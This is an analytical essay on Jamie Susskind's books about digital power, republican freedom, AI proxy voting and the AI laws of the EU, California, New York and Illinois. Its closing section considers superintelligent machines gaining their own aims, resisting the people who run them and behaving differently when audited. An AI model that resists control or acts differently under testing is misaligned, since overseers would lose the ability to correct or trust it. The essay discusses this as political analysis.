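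The persuasion experiments give some support to this forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign used the same few AI models, the companies that built them could decide which positions the models would argue for. Those companies would then have influence even if all their customers had equal access. But the same models could give a small charity the equivalent of a team of champion debaters.

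Companies and governments may also disagree about how a technology should be used. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Susskind expected governments to co-opt private technology, but this dispute shows that companies may resist.

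A review in E-International Relations criticised the book for taking capitalism for granted and for saying little about rivalry between states, which could destroy one another's satellites and the digital systems that rely on them. It also objected that Susskind addresses a general "you", although technology affects particular classes and groups differently. That "you" includes both a warehouse worker who wears a scanner on her wrist and the manager who reads its data, though the scanner tracks only the worker.

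Wealth is the most important omission from Susskind's scheme. Toffler had traced power mainly to violence, wealth and knowledge. Susskind's force loosely parallels violence, and his scrutiny and perception-control loosely parallel knowledge, but he has no category for wealth. *Future Politics* discusses unemployment and the concentration of wealth in two chapters of its part on justice, not in its part on power.

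Susskind could answer that he wanted to describe what is new about digital power, and that money is one way to acquire it. But Lukes (2012) defined power as the capacity to bring about significant effects. By that definition, a company that can raise the price of software a whole industry depends on is powerful whatever its code does. Leaving out economic power also hides the danger that worried Drexler. If AI can do people's work, people lose the ability to bargain by withholding their labour, even if no machine constrains them, watches them or changes what they see.

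## Susskind's remedies and the laws passed since

Susskind thinks people can lose their freedom to a company that treats them well. *Future Politics* (2018) argues this and offers two broad remedies. *The Digital Republic* (2022) proposes institutions that could put them into practice. Since then the European Union and three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, which show how much of his programme legislators were willing to adopt.

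### A platform that could harm its users but does not

Modern arguments about freedom often start from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. People have negative liberty when they can "act unobstructed by others", as *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes him. They have positive liberty when they are their own masters. An addict, for example, may lack positive liberty even if nobody interferes.

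Robin Luke Varghese, who reviewed *Future Politics* in 2026, reports that Susskind finds fault with both of Isaiah Berlin's ideas of liberty, freedom from interference and self-mastery. Software can narrow people's choices without anyone standing in their way, and self-mastery means little if the software helped shape what they want. Berlin warned that a ruler who claims to know people's true selves can coerce them and call it freedom. A company with enough data could also claim to know people's true selves.

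*Future Politics* therefore compares several newer views. They would lead to different opinions about a car that refuses to break the speed limit:

- Digital libertarians believe that "freedom begins where technology ends", so they would want a car without the software.
- Digital liberals want technology designed to leave individuals free, so they might let the car speed when nobody else is at risk.
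- Digital confederalists want people to be able to choose between systems, so a driver who dislikes one maker's rules could buy from another.
- Digital paternalists want technology to protect people from the harm they would do themselves, so they would keep the limit.
- Digital republicans ask who set the limit, and whether drivers can challenge that decision.

Susskind prefers the last view, which he takes from a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and from the contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody holds arbitrary power over them. The view is called republican, but the word here does not refer to the American Republican Party or to opposition to the British monarchy.

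Suppose the owner of a social network can read users' private messages and delete their accounts without giving a reason, but is kind and never does either. The users are free if only interference counts, but not on the republican view, because they keep their accounts and their privacy only while the owner stays kind. Pettit says the same of a slave with a gentle master. The slave may never be whipped but still has to keep the master in a good mood, just as a user might hesitate to criticise the network's owner.

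The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer objected with the example of a gentle giant who could rule a nearby village but prefers to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to call the villagers unfree if there is no real chance that he will interfere with them. If there is a real chance, defenders of negative liberty can take it into account, since they care about how likely interference is.

The objection applies better to giants than to companies, because companies change owners. If each new owner of a platform had a 90 percent chance of being kind, the chance that five in a row would be kind is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Anyone who looks that far ahead has a reason to want safeguards, whichever idea of freedom they hold. The two views still disagree about a platform that nobody will ever abuse, where Susskind would also want safeguards. In Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate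 Big Tech’s unchecked power*, he said that concentrated digital power is a problem "even if we happen to agree with how they exercise that power".

When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, Susskind asked in *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy* why anyone should be allowed that much power over public debate, while most commentators wondered whether Musk would run the company well. Susskind applied the same question to governments. The Romans feared both *dominium*, unaccountable power in private hands, and *imperium*, unaccountable power in the hands of the state. A law that merely moved power from companies to ministers would replace *dominium* with *imperium*.

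### Five models of democracy

*Future Politics* names five models of democracy. They describe different ways of reaching a decision, such as whether to close a local hospital, though Clegg thought the labels pointless in his review of the book.

| Model | How residents would decide | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | They hear the evidence and look for a solution that most reasonable people can accept | Persuasive bots may crowd them out of the discussion |
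| Direct | They all vote by phone, or lend their votes to people they trust, such as a group of doctors and nurses | They may have to vote on many things they have not studied |
| Wiki | They write and edit the plan together, as programmers do with the Linux operating system | People with free time have the most influence |
| Data | A system works out what they want from records of their lives | Records show what people do, which may not be what they think is right |
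| AI | An AI system votes for each resident, or makes the decision itself | They may be unable to understand or challenge the result |

The data model is attractive because it would count people who never vote. But a smoker's shopping records would suggest that they oppose a smoking ban, when they might support one. According to E-International Relations' review of *Future Politics*, Susskind also considers an older objection from John Stuart Mill, that taking part in politics develops people's abilities. People would not develop those abilities by having their data collected.

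Reviewers disagree about which model Susskind favours. Varghese thinks he offers direct or wiki democracy as the answer to data democracy and AI democracy, whereas the E-International Relations review treats wiki democracy as one possibility. Susskind's essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, adapted in part from the book, supports the more cautious reading. He calls constant voting by smartphone "possible, if not necessarily desirable" and says nobody would want a crowd to choose their cancer treatment.

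By 2022 Susskind more clearly preferred small citizen panels to referendums. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), he said he was "not wild about referendums" because they count votes without making people listen to one another. He recommended panels that study an issue for anything from a weekend to six months, as Irish citizens had done on abortion, and wanted them to supplement elected politicians rather than replace them.

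Facebook's experiment with user votes supports Susskind's doubts about referendums. The company began letting users vote on its policies in 2009. Three years later, at least 667,000 people voted on a new set of rules, and 88 percent voted against them. Facebook adopted the new rules anyway, because a vote was binding only if 30 percent of users took part, which meant more than 300 million people. Fewer than 0.07 percent had voted. The company later stopped holding votes, which it was free to do because no law required them.

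### Letting AI vote

*How to survive in a world run by machines* (Rogan, 2019) picks out Susskind's suggestion that governments could consult citizens "thousands of times each day". Only software could answer that often. Susskind took the idea of AI that votes for people from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, and he fairly stated the case that a system that knows a citizen's life and values might represent that citizen better than a tick in a box every few years. This depends on how accurately the system can predict what the citizen would have chosen.

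The Dutch data protection authority tried something close to this before the country's election in October 2025. It gave four chatbots the political views of invented voters, each of whom closely matched a particular party, and asked which party to vote for. In 56 percent of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. The chatbots often advised voters who matched parties nearer the centre to vote for a different party.

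Those chatbots had only a short description of each voter. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University used far more information to build "digital twins" of about 2,000 Americans, drawing on each person's answers to some 500 questions. On questions whose answers the AI had not seen, largely from behavioural economics, the twins matched the people they modelled about 72 percent of the time. People who answered the questions twice repeated their own answers about 82 percent of the time, so the twins came fairly close to the best possible score.

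A larger test by the same group, covering 19 studies, was less encouraging. The twins were about 75 percent accurate, but the correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it modelled was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because people often agree. If three quarters of the public supports free school meals, a proxy that answers yes for everyone is 75 percent accurate without using any information about individual voters. The twins did worse on politics than on personality and social behaviour. They were also more accurate for people who were educated, well-off and politically moderate, so proxies like these would represent some citizens better than others.

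Errors in one direction can change a result even when overall accuracy looks good. Suppose 60 percent of residents want to keep the hospital, and their proxies vote correctly for 65 percent of them. The proxies of the other 40 percent vote correctly 80 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 71 percent, but the share of votes for keeping the hospital is

0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 20% = 47%

and it closes. Random errors that affected both sides equally would shrink the majority without reversing it.

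Better models may reduce these errors, but another objection would remain. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) criticises the hopes that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders place in AI proxies. It argues that politics changes what people want. Opinions about smoking and seat belts shifted, sometimes quickly, because people argued about them. This objection is strongest for new or divisive questions and matters much less for routine ones, such as a library's opening hours.

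### Opening the code and dividing the power

The last part of *Future Politics* offers two institutional remedies, of which transparency is the more familiar. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that algorithms could not go on making decisions about jobs and mortgages as secret "black boxes". One option he discussed was an algorithmic audit, in which a trusted outsider inspects a system and certifies, for instance, that it does not discriminate. The company keeps its trade secrets, as it does when an accountant checks its books.

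The other remedy is a new separation of powers. Just as constitutions keep lawmaking and judging in different hands, Susskind wanted to keep any one company or government from monopolising a form of digital power or controlling several forms. Google, for example, has roughly what Susskind calls force, scrutiny and perception-control, because its Android software determines which apps a phone can run, its services record where people go, and its search engine ranks what they read.

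Competition law might leave such a combination alone if each business had strong rivals. Susskind objected, in a passage quoted in the Boston Review's review of *Future Politics*, that antitrust law is organised around "markets, not forms of power". Rogan was less sure that the old law had failed. If Google and Facebook are almost the only buyers of people's data, they can keep its price low, and regulators already know how to deal with buyers who dominate a market. Rogan's approach might get people a better price for their data, but it could still leave them under constant observation.

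AI assistants make the separation harder than it looked in 2018. A single chatbot can refuse a request, keep a record of the conversation and select which facts to include in an answer. Breaking up the company would not divide these powers, because one product has all three. A regulator would have to change the design, for example by having one organisation store the conversations and another run the model.

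Varghese calls both remedies thin. He asks how anyone can make an algorithm transparent if it is too complex for people to understand, and which institution could enforce a separation of powers on companies that operate across borders. The criticism is correct of *Future Politics*, but the book acknowledges, in a line the Boston Review quotes, that it "isn't intended to offer specific regulatory proposals".

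### What *The Digital Republic* adds

Susskind's second book, published four years before Varghese's review, did offer proposals. It starts from four principles. Law should preserve the democratic state. It should also reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology. Powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the values of the people who live under them. The state should take no more power than it needs.

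The book rejects consent as the main protection for users. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), Susskind said that almost nobody reads terms and conditions, and that those who do cannot negotiate them. A patient need not bargain for competent treatment, because the law imposes duties on doctors whatever the contract says. Susskind wanted similar duties for people who run powerful technologies, including a professional code like the one he was bound by as a barrister, which could end his career if he broke it.

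Susskind also proposed certificates for high-risk products, an inspectorate, and tribunals where people could challenge an algorithm's decision. He wanted competition authorities to consider media diversity and political power as well as prices, and told Bristol Ideas that a citizens' jury might also examine a proposed merger between technology companies. For harms that spread across society, such as damage to public debate, he preferred legal standards to individual lawsuits, because no single user could prove much of a loss.

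Susskind's answer to the problem of complexity is to shift the burden of proof. If somebody makes a credible claim that a system discriminates, the company should have to show that it obeys the law, and "we can't explain it" should not be a defence. Investigators can test for discrimination without reading the code. For example, they can send a bank's lending system thousands of applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex and compare the results. This approach works well for a system with one task, but a general chatbot does thousands, so a company could pass every test an inspector thought of and still fail its users on other tasks.

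Susskind argued that governments with large markets can influence foreign companies by acting alone. German carmakers changed their products when California set emission limits, because they wanted to sell there. He expected international rules to develop from a patchwork of national ones. He also thought this was right in principle, because France and the United States disagree about free speech and neither should have to live under the other's rules.

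In her review of *The Digital Republic*, the sociologist Su-ming Khoo criticized the solutions as familiar and called Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about the state. She also doubted that a theory of abstract non-domination could help people who face racism or poverty, and preferred the practical work of civic groups that have built shared, non-commercial technology since the 1980s. Familiarity is a weak objection, since audits and appeals may be familiar because they work. Her point about the state is stronger. Susskind suggested that a regulator could require platforms to have "adequate systems" against vaccine misinformation. A government that decides what counts as misinformation gains some control over what people see, and a principle of restraint will not stop a government that is unwilling to follow it.

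### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest of the new laws. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for the EU's AI Office. If a model is powerful enough to pose a risk across the EU, its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for banned uses can reach 7 percent or €35 million.

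The Act has another set of rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, which were Susskind's main examples of unaccountable power. Makers must document how these systems work, register many of them in a public database and allow for human oversight. Most makers will check their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027 or later.

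The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require an outside audit. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

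New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

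Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has similar disclosure rules, backed by civil penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the EU's 3 percent penalty would cost it $600 million. American fines may still matter by creating bad publicity or giving private plaintiffs evidence, but they are too small to make a rich company delay a profitable model.

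Together the laws put much of Susskind's first remedy into practice. They require disclosure, and Illinois's audits closely resemble the outside inspection he discussed. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will provide much of the certification he wanted. But the American laws are meant to prevent disasters, so a developer could comply with all three and still use its chatbot to favour one political party.

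None of the four laws includes Susskind's separation of powers. The closest measure is in another European law, the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services unless the user consents. That limits scrutiny a little, but it relies on consent, which Susskind considers a trap. The four laws also do not license AI engineers or executives as professionals or give citizens' juries a part in decisions. They do little to restrain governments. The AI Act limits police use of live facial recognition but exempts military and national security systems, and the three state laws regulate companies.

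The resemblances do not show that Susskind influenced these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year before *The Digital Republic* came out, and Susskind mentioned it as one of several measures on the way. The evidence that one state influenced another is stronger. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's framework. This fits Susskind's expectation of a patchwork in which large markets set the pattern, although he was thinking more of countries than of states.

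### "Post-Politics"

All these remedies assume that people still control the machines. The last chapter of *Future Politics*, "Post-Politics", considers two ways politics as people have known it might end. In one, a rich minority uses technology to become so much healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than everyone else that the two groups no longer see each other as equals, or even as the same kind of being. In the other, superintelligent machines develop a will of their own and people lose control of history.

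Susskind (2018) gives the chapter the last five of the book's 366 pages. He takes the prospect seriously enough to end with it but thinks the period before it deserves far more attention. The Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, an essay that overlaps with his own, similarly says that people may one day submit to "a singular superintelligence" but that "we are not there yet—or even close". It recommends planning for systems that each do a limited task.

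That approach was sensible in 2018, but the assumption about limited tasks has held up poorly, since one model can now write software, give legal advice and argue about politics. Susskind had partly allowed for this. According to Rogan, he thought that enough specialised systems behind a single interface might be impossible to tell apart from a general intelligence, so the difference mattered little for politics.

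Susskind's remedies would be harder to apply to a machine with its own aims. A company obeys a tribunal's order to reverse an algorithm's decision because it has property to lose and managers who can go to prison. A machine with its own aims, and enough power to resist the people who run it, would not have those reasons to obey. Audits might reveal its aims while people could still change or switch off the system, provided the machine did not behave differently when tested. Susskind ends the chapter by insisting that, until politics disappears or turns into something else, "the fates of liberty, democracy and social justice are in our hands".
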